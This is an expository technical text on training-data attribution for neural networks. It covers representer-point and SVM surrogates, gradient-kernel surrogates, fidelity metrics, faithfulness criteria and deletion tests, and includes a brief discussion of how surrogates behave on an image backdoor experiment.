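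Few output layers satisfy both conditions after the original training, so the method refits the layer, and the sum describes the refitted layer. If the original training penalised the output weights and ran to convergence, the same equation holds for the network's own output layer and no surrogate is needed. Even then, the terms may not belong to the stored examples. Yolcu and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a weight penalty, but they also cropped and flipped the photographs at random, so the terms for its own output layer would belong to the altered copies.

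An exact sum also may not be unique. A training set usually has more examples than a feature vector has coordinates, in which case infinitely many sets of example weights produce the same $w_c$. If A had a duplicate in the training set, moving weight from one copy to the other would not change any logit. The representer formula selects one set by tying each weight to the loss, which gives identical examples with the same label equal credit. This is a reasonable convention, but the predictions alone do not determine it.

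Because $a_{ic}$ does not depend on the input, an example with a large weight can rank near the top for many different inputs. If the encoder has collapsed each class to nearly a single point, the similarities hardly vary and every toxic prediction gets nearly the same list. *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs* describes the same weakness in attribution methods that measure sensitivity at the last layer, which tend to explain the class rather than the individual prediction. The paper argues that this happens because deep networks come to behave like support vector machines.

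### A support vector machine on the same features

Yolcu and colleagues build their surrogate from a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to keep the classes apart by a fixed margin. They first called the method DualView, and the journal version appeared in 2025 as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*. The SVM takes the last-layer features and the training labels and minimises

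$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \big[\,w_{y_i}\cdot h_i - \max_{c\neq y_i} w_c\cdot h_i\,\big]\Big)$$

The expression in square brackets is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. A toxic training sentence that scores 1.4 for "toxic" and 0.9 for "benign" has a gap of 0.5, so its shortfall $\xi_i$ is 0.5. A toxic sentence that scores 2.1 and 0.6 has a gap of 1.5 and adds nothing to the total.

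Solving this problem in its dual form, a standard technique for SVMs, yields a non-negative number $\alpha_{ic}$ for each example and class. For each example these numbers add up to C, and they determine the example weights:

$$w_c = \sum_i a_{ic}\, h_i, \qquad a_{ic} = \begin{cases} C - \alpha_{iy_i} & \text{if } c = y_i \\ -\alpha_{ic} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An example with a gap above 1 has all of C assigned to its own class, which makes all its weights zero. If the gap is below 1, all of C goes to the strongest rival class, so the example has a weight of +C for its own class and −C for the rival. For instance, a training photograph of a fox that looks rather like a wolf raises the "fox" score of similar images, lowers their "wolf" score by the same amount, and doesn't change their scores for other animals. Examples with a gap of exactly 1 get weights in between.

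Only the examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of it affect W, and these are called the support vectors. The others more than satisfy the requirement, so their shortfall is zero and stays zero if W changes slightly. Deleting all of them and refitting the SVM would give the same W. Softmax gives no such guarantee, since $1-p$ gets small but never reaches zero. However, the SVM's weights are coarser than softmax's. All examples inside the margin have the same weight, C, so their order in an explanation depends on similarity alone.

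The parameter C controls how soft the margin is. A larger C penalizes shortfalls more heavily, so the SVM fits the training labels more closely and relies on fewer support vectors. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, Yolcu and colleagues found in 2025 that with C = 0.1 the top 0.1% of training images accounted for all of the attribution. By contrast, with two classes and C close enough to zero, every gap stays below 1, every training example has weight C, and the toxic score is C times the total similarity to toxic examples minus the total similarity to benign ones. The explanation then includes the whole training set, as it nearly did for L-means.

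The number of examples behind a prediction depends on C, which the builder chooses, so it is not a fact about the network. Two SVMs fitted to the same features with different values of C can have different lists of examples, each exact for its own SVM. Yolcu and colleagues show that sparsity has to come from the fitting. When they instead kept only the largest representer weights, the surrogate usually matched the network much less well.

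In theory, an SVM should resemble the network because gradient descent, in several kinds of model, tends towards solutions with large margins. Yolcu and colleagues cite proofs that networks converge to kernel SVMs under certain conditions. An ordinary network that stopped training after a fixed number of epochs may not meet those conditions, so Yolcu and colleagues test the match. They describe the attributions as adding up approximately to the network's output, but the attributions add up to the SVM's score, and the network's logit can be many times larger. This is because the SVM's training objective doesn't favour widening a gap between class scores beyond 1, while a network may give the same training example a gap of 12.

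### Contributions and small changes in the training data

Yolcu and colleagues also connect their scores to influence functions. They state a theorem that reducing one training example's contribution to the SVM's objective by a tiny amount changes a class score at a rate equal to that example's attribution score, provided the example does not lie exactly on the margin. If this held generally, the terms of the sum would also predict the effects of small changes to the training data.

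A small case shows that the theorem needs a further condition. Take a two-class SVM with one feature, C = 0.8 and a single weight w, which multiplies the feature to give a toxic score. Two toxic examples have features of 1 and 0.5, and all other examples are far outside the margin. The SVM minimises

$$\tfrac12 w^2 + 0.8\,\max(0,\,1-w) + 0.8\,\max(0,\,1-0.5w)$$

and the minimum is at w = 1. The first example is on the margin with a weight of 0.6, and the second is inside it with a weight of 0.8. For a test input with a feature of 1, they contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to a score of 1.

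The second example is not on the margin, so according to the theorem the score should fall at a rate of 0.4 as that example loses influence. But the score does not change at first, because the weight of the first example rises to compensate. Deleting the second example and refitting raises the first example's weight to its limit of 0.8, and the score falls to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. The proof assumes that the objective is smooth at the solution, but it has a kink there whenever an example sits exactly on the margin, as some usually do in fitted SVMs. The decomposition is still valid, since 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, but those numbers do not predict how the score changes when an example is removed.

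### Which parts of a training example matter

A list of influential photographs doesn't show whether the animal's face or the grass behind it mattered. To show this, a second component of DualXDA takes one attribution score, $a_{ic}(h_i\cdot h)$, and passes it backwards through the encoder with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. One pass to the test image and another to the training image produce a pair of heatmaps for that score.

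Yolcu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a photograph that the network correctly classified as a wolf. In an ordinary heatmap, the ears and fur counted for "wolf" but, puzzlingly, the eyes and snout counted against it. The strongest training examples in favour were wolves in grassy or leafy places, and the strongest against were all foxes. When the photograph was paired with these foxes, the negative scores came from the eyes and snouts of both animals. Foxes in the training data had similar faces, so the face was weak evidence for a wolf.

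They also edited a handwritten "2" to see whether the scores changed as the heatmaps suggested. Of its top five training examples, the first three had a similar upper arc and the other two did not. Erasing the arc from the test image reduced the scores of the first three by about 67% on average and those of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base instead reduced them by about 60% and 70%, respectively. The experiment covers only one digit, and because the recomputed scores come from the SVM, it tests the heatmaps against the surrogate rather than the network's own decisions.

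Using only last-layer features keeps the computation small. ResNet-50, the network for the animal photographs, has about 25.6 million parameters, but its feature vectors have 2,048 numbers, and each attribution score takes one inner product of that length. In 2025 Yolcu and colleagues reported that computing scores for the whole training set took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test input. Fitting the SVM is slower because standard algorithms do not run well in parallel. Yolcu and colleagues suggest stopping the fitting early, which worked in their experience but gives weights slightly different from those of the optimal SVM.

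### Kernels built from the gradients of every layer

An inner product of last-layer features compares only what the encoder produces at its end. Two inputs can have similar final features for different reasons, and the earlier layers might reveal the difference. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a kernel that involves every weight in the network. For each input they take the gradient of each logit with respect to all the weights θ. The inner product of two such gradients is the empirical neural tangent kernel:

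$$g_c(x) = \nabla_\theta\, z_c(x), \qquad k_{cc'}(x_i,x) = g_c(x_i)\cdot g_{c'}(x)$$

Nudging the weights in the direction $g_c(x_i)$ raises the logit of training example i as fast as possible. To a first approximation, the same nudge changes the logit of the other input x in proportion to the dot product $g_c(x_i)\cdot g_c(x)$. Two inputs are similar by this measure if nudging the weights to raise the logit of one also raises the logit of the other.

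The last-layer kernel accounts for only part of the similarity in the tangent kernel. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers computes $z = b\,a\,x$, where a = 2 is the encoder weight and b = 3 is the output weight. The feature is 2x, so the last-layer kernel for inputs x and x′ is 4xx′. The gradient with respect to b is this feature, and the gradient with respect to a is 3x, so the tangent kernel is 4xx′ + 9xx′ = 13xx′. The encoder weight contributes more than two-thirds of the similarity.

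The full kernel has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of classes. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10 classes, that makes a table of 500,000 by 500,000 numbers, about a terabyte at four bytes each. Engel and colleagues therefore use an approximation, the trace kernel. It compares each class's gradient only with the same class's gradient, adds the results and rescales them so that identical inputs always score 1:

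$$k(x_i,x) = \frac{\sum_c g_c(x_i)\cdot g_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_c \|g_c(x_i)\|^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_c \|g_c(x)\|^2}}$$

The table shrinks by a factor of 100, to about 10 gigabytes, but storing the gradients would still take far more memory. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 10 gradients for each of 50,000 images would take up about 22 terabytes. Anyone without that much memory has to compute the same gradients repeatedly.

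Random projection reduces the storage needed. Engel and colleagues multiply each gradient by a matrix of random numbers that converts it to a vector of 10,240 coordinates, whatever the size of the network. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection approximately preserves most of the geometry. The stored gradients for ResNet-18 then take about 20 gigabytes. Multiplying every gradient by the random matrix takes extra computation, but it makes the later comparisons roughly a thousand times shorter.

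The pseudo-kernel is a variant that needs one gradient per image instead of ten, because it adds up the logits of all the classes before taking the gradient. If increasing a weight raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit by the same amount, the two effects cancel in this sum, while the trace kernel counts both.

With a kernel in hand, Engel and colleagues fit a weight $W_{ci}$ for each class and training example and a constant $b_c$ for each class, by minimising cross-entropy on the network's own training set. The attribution score is

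$$A_c(x,x_i) = W_{ci}\,k(x,x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N}$$

Dividing the constant equally among the examples makes the scores add up to the surrogate's logit. Every example gets the same share, which is 0.00001 for a constant of 0.5 and 50,000 images, so the share gives no information about any particular example. Explaining a new prediction requires a gradient for each class and a comparison with every stored image, which takes considerably more computation than an inner product of final features.

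Several other gradient methods use gradients of the loss, which can't be computed without the correct label for the new input. The kernel uses gradients of the logits, so it needs no label. This is convenient in a moderation system, where nobody has yet judged the new sentence. Engel and colleagues found in 2023 that their surrogates' outputs correlated consistently with those of image and text networks, and that the trace kernel was the most dependable of the kernels they tried.

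### How far the kernel-machine theory reaches

Engel and colleagues motivate their choice of kernel by citing Domingos (2020) and Bell and colleagues (2023) for the theoretical result that a network trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a kernel machine, that is, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. This result doesn't seem to justify their whole approach, and a short derivation shows what it covers.

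Take a network with one output z and a loss summed over the training examples. One small training step with step size η changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i \ell'_i\, g(x_i)$, where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output for it. The output for any other input x then changes by $-\eta \sum_i \ell'_i\, k(x_i,x)$, where k is the tangent kernel at that moment. Adding up all the steps, in the limit of very small ones, gives

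$$z_T(x) = z_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\; k_t(x_i,x)\,dt$$

The trained network's output is the untrained network's output plus one term per training example. These terms decompose the effect of training, which is a good reason to look for surrogates among kernel machines built from gradients.

The kernel in the formula, however, is accumulated over all of training. During training, $k_t$ changes with the weights, and $\ell'_i(t)$ is large while the network gets an example wrong and small afterwards. Engel and colleagues use only the kernel of the finished network and fit new example weights. The two kernels would coincide, up to scale, if the tangent kernel stayed fixed during training, which happens in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks. Engel and colleagues note that such networks do not learn features the way real ones do. For a real network, a surrogate with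 the final kernel may not match the network's predictions, so it has to be checked against them.

TracIn, one of the methods that Yolcu and colleagues compare with their own, follows the formula more closely. It sums inner products of loss gradients over checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the step size at that point. This preserves some of the training history but requires saving the checkpoints and computing gradients at each one.

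Even the exact integral would not show how the output would change if an example were removed. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a sentence. Each receives half of the pair's total contribution. If a developer deletes one copy and retrains until the loss is equally low, the remaining copy may contribute nearly as much as the pair did, leaving the output almost unchanged. Each term in the integral describes an example's part in the training run that took place, with all the other examples present. The refitted output layer and the SVM instead start from a finished encoder and don't account for how it was trained.

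### Twins that retrieve cases

Like the surrogates above, the twin systems that Keane and Kenny surveyed leave the decision to the network, but they return past cases instead of terms of a sum. Suppose the network in the house-price example values a house at £300,000 and the three most similar past sales average £260,000. The twin has still retrieved correctly, because the retrieved prices don't have to match the network's estimate. To check whether the cases could have supported that estimate, a builder has to generate a prediction from the twin as well and compare the two, which turns the twin into a testable surrogate.

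### Fitting to the labels or to the network's outputs

A surrogate can learn from the labels in the training set or from the network's outputs for the same examples. Engel and colleagues say that ideally the surrogate's probabilities would equal the network's for every input, but the loss they minimise compares the surrogate with the true labels. Yolcu and colleagues also train their SVM on labels. Both surrogates therefore learn the same task as the network, with help from its features or gradients, and may agree with it partly because they and the network both predict the correct label.

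The representer formula makes the difference concrete. Replace the label by a general target $t_{ic}$, and an example's weight becomes

$$a_{ic} = \frac{t_{ic} - p_{ic}}{2\lambda N}$$

Suppose a harmless sentence in the training set is mislabeled "toxic". The network didn't learn this error and gives the sentence a toxic probability of 0.1, while the surrogate gives it 0.15. If the targets are the labels, t is 1 and the sentence's weight is proportional to 0.85, among the largest in the training set. The explanation for similar sentences would then present it as strong support for "toxic", although the network didn't learn its label. If the targets are the network's outputs, t is 0.1 and the weight is proportional to −0.05.

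Fitting to the network's outputs rather than to the labels imitates the network more directly, but it weakens the connection to the data. A label then affects the explanation only to the extent that the network learned it, so a person who wants to contest a wrong label may find that it had no effect on the explanation. The choice makes little difference for examples that the network fitted closely, including any mislabelled ones it memorised, because its outputs on them are nearly the same as the labels.

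Konstantinov, Kozlov and colleagues (2024), in *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods*, use only the model's outputs. They fit a separate surrogate for each input, in five steps:

1. Find the training examples nearest to the input.
2. Take the corner points $x^*_1, \dots, x^*_d$ of the region that these neighbours enclose.
3. Generate random mixtures of the corners, with proportions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ that are non-negative and add up to one.
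4. Run each mixture through the model and record the output.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the proportions, $b_1\lambda_1 + \dots + b_d\lambda_d$.

If three neighbours have fitted coefficients of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and the input is a mixture of 50%, 30% and 20% of them, they contribute 0.45, 0.06 and 0.12 to a predicted output of 0.63. LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by perturbing the input, often into regions where the model had no training data and may behave erratically. Using mixtures of close neighbours addresses this objection because they are more likely to stay near the data. But in high-dimensional data, an input will rarely lie inside the region that a few neighbours enclose, and no mixture can exactly reproduce an input outside it.

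The coefficient $b_i$ estimates the model's output at a corner point. It does not depend on the label of the example there, or on whether that example was in the training set. An example the model had never seen would receive the same score if it replaced a training example at the same position.

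## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the original model

An evaluator should measure a surrogate's fidelity before interpreting the contributions of its training examples. Fidelity has several measures, and a surrogate can score well on one and badly on another.

### Accuracy, agreement and shared errors

The easiest measure to compute is the surrogate's test accuracy minus the network's. A difference of zero shows only that the two models make the same number of mistakes. If two toxicity classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 sentences right, they can agree on all 1,000 or disagree on as many as 200, depending on how many sentences they both get wrong. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite evidence that equally accurate classifiers can often disagree about individual cases.

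Label agreement, the share of inputs to which both models give the same label, reveals the 200 disagreements. An evaluator can compute it on any collection of inputs because it doesn't require correct labels. However, two accurate models agree on most inputs because both are right. If each model's 100 mistakes fall at random, the models share about 10 of them and agree on about 820 sentences, so an agreement of 82% would be no evidence that one model imitates the other.

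To remove the cases that both models get right, Engel and colleagues use a misclassification coincidence rate. It divides the number of inputs to which both models give the same wrong label by the number that at least one of them gets wrong. For two models that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 sentences, the three measures compare as follows:

| How the mistakes fall | Accuracy difference | Label agreement | Coincidence of errors |
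|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 sentences | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| At random (10 shared) | 0 | 82% | 0.05 |
| No sentence shared | 0 | 80% | 0.00 |

The coincidence rate distinguishes imitation of the original model from agreement that arises because both models are accurate, but it may be based on very few inputs. One of Engel and colleagues' digit classifiers is 99.64% accurate on 1,960 test images, which leaves about seven errors to compare. The rate also requires correct labels and does not account for how confident either model was.

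### Correlating the probabilities

Confidence matters because a surrogate can return the right label with a probability of 0.51 where the network gives 0.99. Correlation across the test set compares the probabilities themselves. For network probabilities $a_i$ and surrogate probabilities $b_i$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

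Yeh and colleagues used Pearson correlation to test their representer surrogates. Engel and colleagues object that it can be close to 1 for unrelated models. For example, two classifiers with independent errors might each be right on 99% of a set that is half toxic and half benign. If both give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, almost all the points in a plot of one classifier's probabilities against the other's lie in two tight clusters, near (0, 0) and (1, 1). These clusters alone produce a correlation of about 0.96.

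Kendall's tau compares the order of the probabilities instead. A pair of inputs is concordant if both models give the higher probability to the same member of the pair, and discordant if they don't:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{concordant pairs} + \text{discordant pairs}}$$

In the example, nearly all pairs of one toxic and one benign sentence are concordant, but only half of the pairs within a class are. Tau is therefore about 0.48, which leaves a much wider range of higher scores for models that really are related.

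That baseline applies to the probability of a fixed class, such as "toxic". Engel and colleagues describe their main measure as comparing the probability of the correct class, which varies by input. Two unrelated models would then have a tau near zero, but independently trained networks may still score well above zero because they tend to give the correct class a low probability on the same inputs. A second network trained from another random seed would be a useful control. If the surrogate matches the original no better than the second network does, it may have learned the task without learning anything particular to the original. Engel and colleagues trained up to 100 networks per task from different seeds, but in their tables they compare each surrogate only with its own network.

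Tau depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. Suppose a network gives four sentences toxic probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a surrogate gives them 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Tau is 1 because the order is the same. Yet the surrogate labels all four sentences toxic, while the network labels only two toxic. The average difference between the probabilities, 0.36, would show this mismatch. Engel and colleagues argue that a tau of 1 is enough because some invertible function then converts one model's probabilities into the other's, and they fit straight lines and S-shaped curves to do this. But the contributions of the training examples add up to the surrogate's logit before the conversion, and after an S-shaped conversion they no longer add up to the network's logit.

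### How well gradient kernels did in 2023

Engel and colleagues tested the trace kernel, which compares inputs by the gradients of every layer, on eight combinations of network and dataset. Four used small two-class networks for digits, clothing and photographs, with 100 trained copies of each. Three used larger networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2) on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The last used BERT, fine-tuned from four seeds to judge whether sentences in the CoLA dataset are grammatical.

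Tau ranged from 0.70 for MobileNetV2 to 0.88 for the clothing network. Ignoring ties, the surrogates put between 85% and 94% of input pairs in the same order as their networks. A smaller accuracy difference did not always mean a higher tau. The clothing surrogate had the highest tau although it was 2.2 points less accurate than its network, while one digit surrogate was within 0.03 points of its network and had a tau of only 0.71.

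Engel and colleagues then compared six kernels on ResNet-18 and BERT. The embedding kernel sums similarities between activations at several layers, and the last-layer kernel is the cosine similarity between final feature vectors. The "errors" columns show the misclassification coincidence rate, and accuracy differences are in percentage points.

| Kernel | ResNet-18 tau | Accuracy difference | Errors | BERT tau | Accuracy difference | Errors |
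|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.809 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| Trace, not rescaled | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.800 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

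(Another table in the same paper gives the trace kernel a tau of 0.78 on BERT.) Every surrogate is within 0.6 points of its network's accuracy, so an evaluator could not have used accuracy to choose a kernel. The trace kernel has the highest tau on both networks. On BERT, however, ranking the kernels by coincidence of errors almost reverses the order, with the last-layer kernel first.

With two classes, the coincidence rate R and the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ also determine how often the labels differ:

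$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{(e_1+e_2)(1-R)}{1+R}$$

BERT is wrong on about 16.6% of the sentences. By this formula, the trace-kernel surrogate gives a different label from BERT on about 6.5% of them, and the last-layer surrogate on about 1.6%. The last-layer surrogate's low rate makes sense because BERT's own output layer is a linear function of the same features. The last-layer kernel is therefore the better choice here for explaining labels, and the trace kernel is better for explaining which sentences BERT was more confident about. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the coincidence rate makes it harder to choose a best kernel, but they still recommend the trace kernel as the most consistent.

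For networks with few classes, the researchers suggest the projected trace kernel, mainly because it takes less computation. On ResNet-18, it took 1.12 hours to compute, compared with 389 hours for the full trace kernel.

Fitting a surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the correct labels mostly reduced fidelity in these experiments, though one might expect it to help. The trace kernel's tau fell from 0.776 to 0.442 on ResNet-18 and from 0.809 to 0.50 on BERT. The projected pseudo-kernel on ResNet-18 was an exception, with its tau rising from 0.407 to 0.671. Engel and colleagues speculate that correct labels work better because the surrogate then solves the same optimisation problem the network did.

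### A surrogate that failed on triggered images

All of these figures come from ordinary test data. Engel and colleagues also put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them "deer". A network trained on this data classifies ordinary images normally but classifies nearly any image with a yellow square as a deer. They measured fidelity on the test images with and without the square.

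| Kernel | Clean tau | Clean accuracy difference | Triggered tau | Triggered accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.643 | +0.45 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
| Trace, not rescaled | 0.344 | +0.87 | 0.125 | +0.13 |
| Projected trace | 0.565 | +0.09 | 0.418 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 0.554 | +0.07 | 0.665 | −1.3 |
| Embedding | 0.430 | −2.73 | 0.261 | −13.98 |
| Last-layer | 0.552 | −3.50 | 0.454 | −81.25 |

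On triggered images, "accuracy" must mean agreement with the attacker's label, deer. By the original labels, a network that calls almost everything a deer would be right only about 10% of the time, and no surrogate could score 81 points lower. Since the last-layer surrogate did score 81 points below the network, the network called at least 81% of the triggered images deer and the surrogate at most 19%. For most of these images, the surrogate's contributions would explain a prediction the network did not make.

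Tau on clean images did not predict this. The last-layer kernel scored 0.552, almost the same as the two projected kernels, which stayed within 1.3 points of the network's accuracy on triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was somewhat more informative, since the two kernels that lost the most there also did worst on triggered images. But a loss of 3.5 points on clean images gives little reason to expect a loss of 81 on triggered ones. Even on triggered images, the last-layer kernel had a higher tau than three others, including the unrescaled trace kernel, whose accuracy was nearly identical to the network's.

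The failure is odd because the network itself predicts "deer" from its last-layer features. Those features must contain the necessary information, so the surrogate probably lost it through its learned weights or the rescaling in its kernel.

Engel and colleagues also used each kernel to detect triggered images, flagging a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the yellow square. Five kernels did this with precision and recall above 99.7%. For the last-layer kernel, they report a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61%, which cannot both be right. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, a filter that catches half of the triggered ones has a precision of at least 34%, even if it also flags every clean image. The two numbers are probably swapped, in which case the filter caught fewer than 2% of the triggered images.

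A surrogate and its network can also differ in how vulnerable they are to deliberate attacks. Engel and colleagues studied networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and found that support vector machines built on tangent kernels were much more vulnerable than the networks to small input changes designed to cause errors.

Evaluators need to measure fidelity on the kind of input that people will ask about. In a moderation system, the posts that users dispute are not a random sample of all posts, and some users write to get past the filter. An evaluator can sample disputed posts and compute label agreement between the surrogate and the network without needing the correct labels. The system can also compare the two outputs each time it explains a decision, and withhold the explanation when they differ.

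### Whether a close match is enough

Rudin (2019) objects to this whole approach. As Vidal and Ferry summarise her argument, people should use inherently interpretable models wherever possible, and an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and another source of error. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 98% of decisions, 2 in every 100 explanations concern a label the network did not give. Checking each label removes those cases, but it doesn't show that the other 98 explanations identify what the network relied on. Vidal and Ferry accept the preference for interpretable models but add that more complex ones often predict better, so explanations after the fact are still needed.

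A narrower defence is that fidelity can suffice if evaluators measure it first and limit their claims accordingly. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) follow this order in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*. They trained DeBERTa models to score school essays on two traits, expression and conventions, for three writing prompts with about 12,700 essays each. They tried to reproduce the models' scores from 61 measurable features of the writing, such as sentence length and vocabulary. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did this best, accounting for between 81% and 95% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores on essays the forests had not seen. Hemenway and Wolfe then examined which features most influenced the forests' predictions.

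Hemenway and Wolfe wanted to see whether the scores broadly reflect the qualities in the marking rubric, and a pattern across thousands of essays can hold even if the surrogate's scores sometimes differ from the network's. The same surrogate would be weaker evidence in one student's appeal, especially since it leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. A random forest is also too complex to read directly, so they needed another method, SHAP, to estimate the importance of each feature. They state that a surrogate explains the behaviour it can reproduce and does not reveal the network's internal computations. The explanations concern features of the essays, so they don't show which training essays led the model to score that way.

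### Identical outputs from different examples

For some models, a builder can eliminate the mismatch. Vidal and Ferry distinguish surrogates that match the original model on a sample of inputs from surrogates that match it on every possible input. The main examples of the second kind are for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A method that Vidal and Schiffer published in 2020 converts an ensemble into the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same predictions.

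Checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Vidal and Ferry review two 2026 studies on shrinking an ensemble without changing its predictions. Both guarantee unchanged predictions only on inputs that resemble the data, and one also requires the ensemble to be confident on those inputs. Such a guarantee might not cover an image with an unexpected yellow square.

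All of this work concerns how predictions depend on input features. It would not solve attribution to training data, because two models can give the same label to every input while depending on different training examples. Suppose a classifier's only input is a hostility score, and its training set has benign sentences with scores of 3 and 4 and toxic ones with scores of 6 and 7.

- A support vector machine that separates the classes with the widest margin puts its boundary at 5, halfway between the sentences at 4 and 6. The other two sentences have no effect.
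- A nearest-centre classifier averages each class, giving centres at 3.5 and 6.5, and also puts its boundary at 5. All four sentences contribute.

The two classifiers give the same label to every possible input. Deleting the sentence at 3 and refitting both leaves the support vector machine's boundary at 5, but moves the benign centre to 4 and the other classifier's boundary to 5.25. The support vector machine then labels a new sentence at 5.1 toxic, while the other classifier labels it benign. If one of these models were a surrogate for the other, its list of responsible examples would be wrong despite perfect fidelity.

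Engel and colleagues concede that they have no guarantee their surrogates reason as the networks do. They say that, on the strictest reading of their work, this correspondence is an assumption to test for each new pair of network and surrogate.

### Defining faithfulness by what happens after a change

The deletion exposed a difference that no comparison of outputs could have found. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build their definition of faithfulness on changes of this sort, which they call interventions. The paper is a developer's account of its own product, Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. An attribution is faithful, by their definition, if it meets two conditions:

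- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts how much the output changes under an intervention, to within a stated tolerance ξ, so that $|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$, where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the logit and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ the predicted one.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered state, so that the change in output is not just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

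Masking a word is a valid intervention on Steerling-8B because it was trained to fill in masked words. For a model trained without masks, the same test might measure only the effect of unfamiliar input. If an attribution gives a word a score of 0.5 and masking the word lowers the logit by 0.45, the score and the drop agree to within a tolerance of 0.1.

Madsen and colleagues apply these conditions to input words and to concepts represented inside the model. They attribute predictions to training data by searching for similar examples with the model's own encoder, and they explicitly make no claim about influence. Extending the definition to training examples would mean intervening by removing an example and refitting. This would easily satisfy validity, since a training set with one sentence fewer is still an ordinary training set. Agreement would be harder to satisfy. In the earlier two-example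 support vector machine, the second example contributed 0.4 to the score, but deleting it and refitting lowered the score by only 0.2. The contributions added up exactly, but they would fail the agreement test at a tolerance of 0.1.

The choice of intervention also affects which explanation scores better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria test a selection of words from the input. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when only the selected words remain, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected words are deleted, and a larger drop is better.

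Suppose a classifier gives a four-word sentence a toxic probability of 0.9, and the probability changes as follows when only two words remain:

| Words kept | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.3 |

An explanation that selects words 1 and 2 has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2, while one that selects words 1 and 3 has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6. The first is better on sufficiency because words 1 and 2 support the prediction by themselves, but the second is better on comprehensiveness because the prediction depends more on words 1 and 3.

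Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their criterion by what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for. Their main case is the notice in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Their analysis covers input features only, and their framework excludes tests that retrain the model. Still, a list of training examples is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that training on those examples alone would produce the prediction, or that training without them would change it.

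### What a replacement wrapper still has to show

A replacement wrapper avoids most of these problems for its own decisions because there is no second model to match. It partly follows Rudin's advice, since its last step is transparent, but the encoder is as opaque as before.

A wrapper's examples don't necessarily explain the original model's predictions, even when the two models have similar accuracy. In 2023, Su and colleagues replaced DeBERTa's output layer with a decision tree. On a test set of 940 ToxiGen statements, the tree missed about 34 more harmful statements than the output layer but made only about two more errors overall, so it must have correctly classified about 32 more benign ones. The tree and the output layer therefore disagree on at least 66 statements, or 7% of the test set, and the tree's examples cannot explain DeBERTa's labels for those statements.

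For the remaining statements, someone who builds a wrapper to explain DeBERTa needs a further argument. The shared encoder provides part of it. If a nearest-neighbour wrapper finds two sentences close together, they are also close in the features that DeBERTa's output layer receives, which supports a claim about how the encoder represents them. Claiming that DeBERTa classified one sentence as toxic because it had trained on the other requires evidence about DeBERTa's training, such as how its prediction changes after retraining it without that example.

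## Testing an attribution by removing the examples

The most direct way to test whether a prediction depended on the training examples that an attribution names is to delete them, refit the model on the rest, and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the deleted examples are a flip set for that prediction. Small flip sets are useful to people contesting a decision, because they can argue for overturning it if they show that those few examples are mislabelled or irrelevant.

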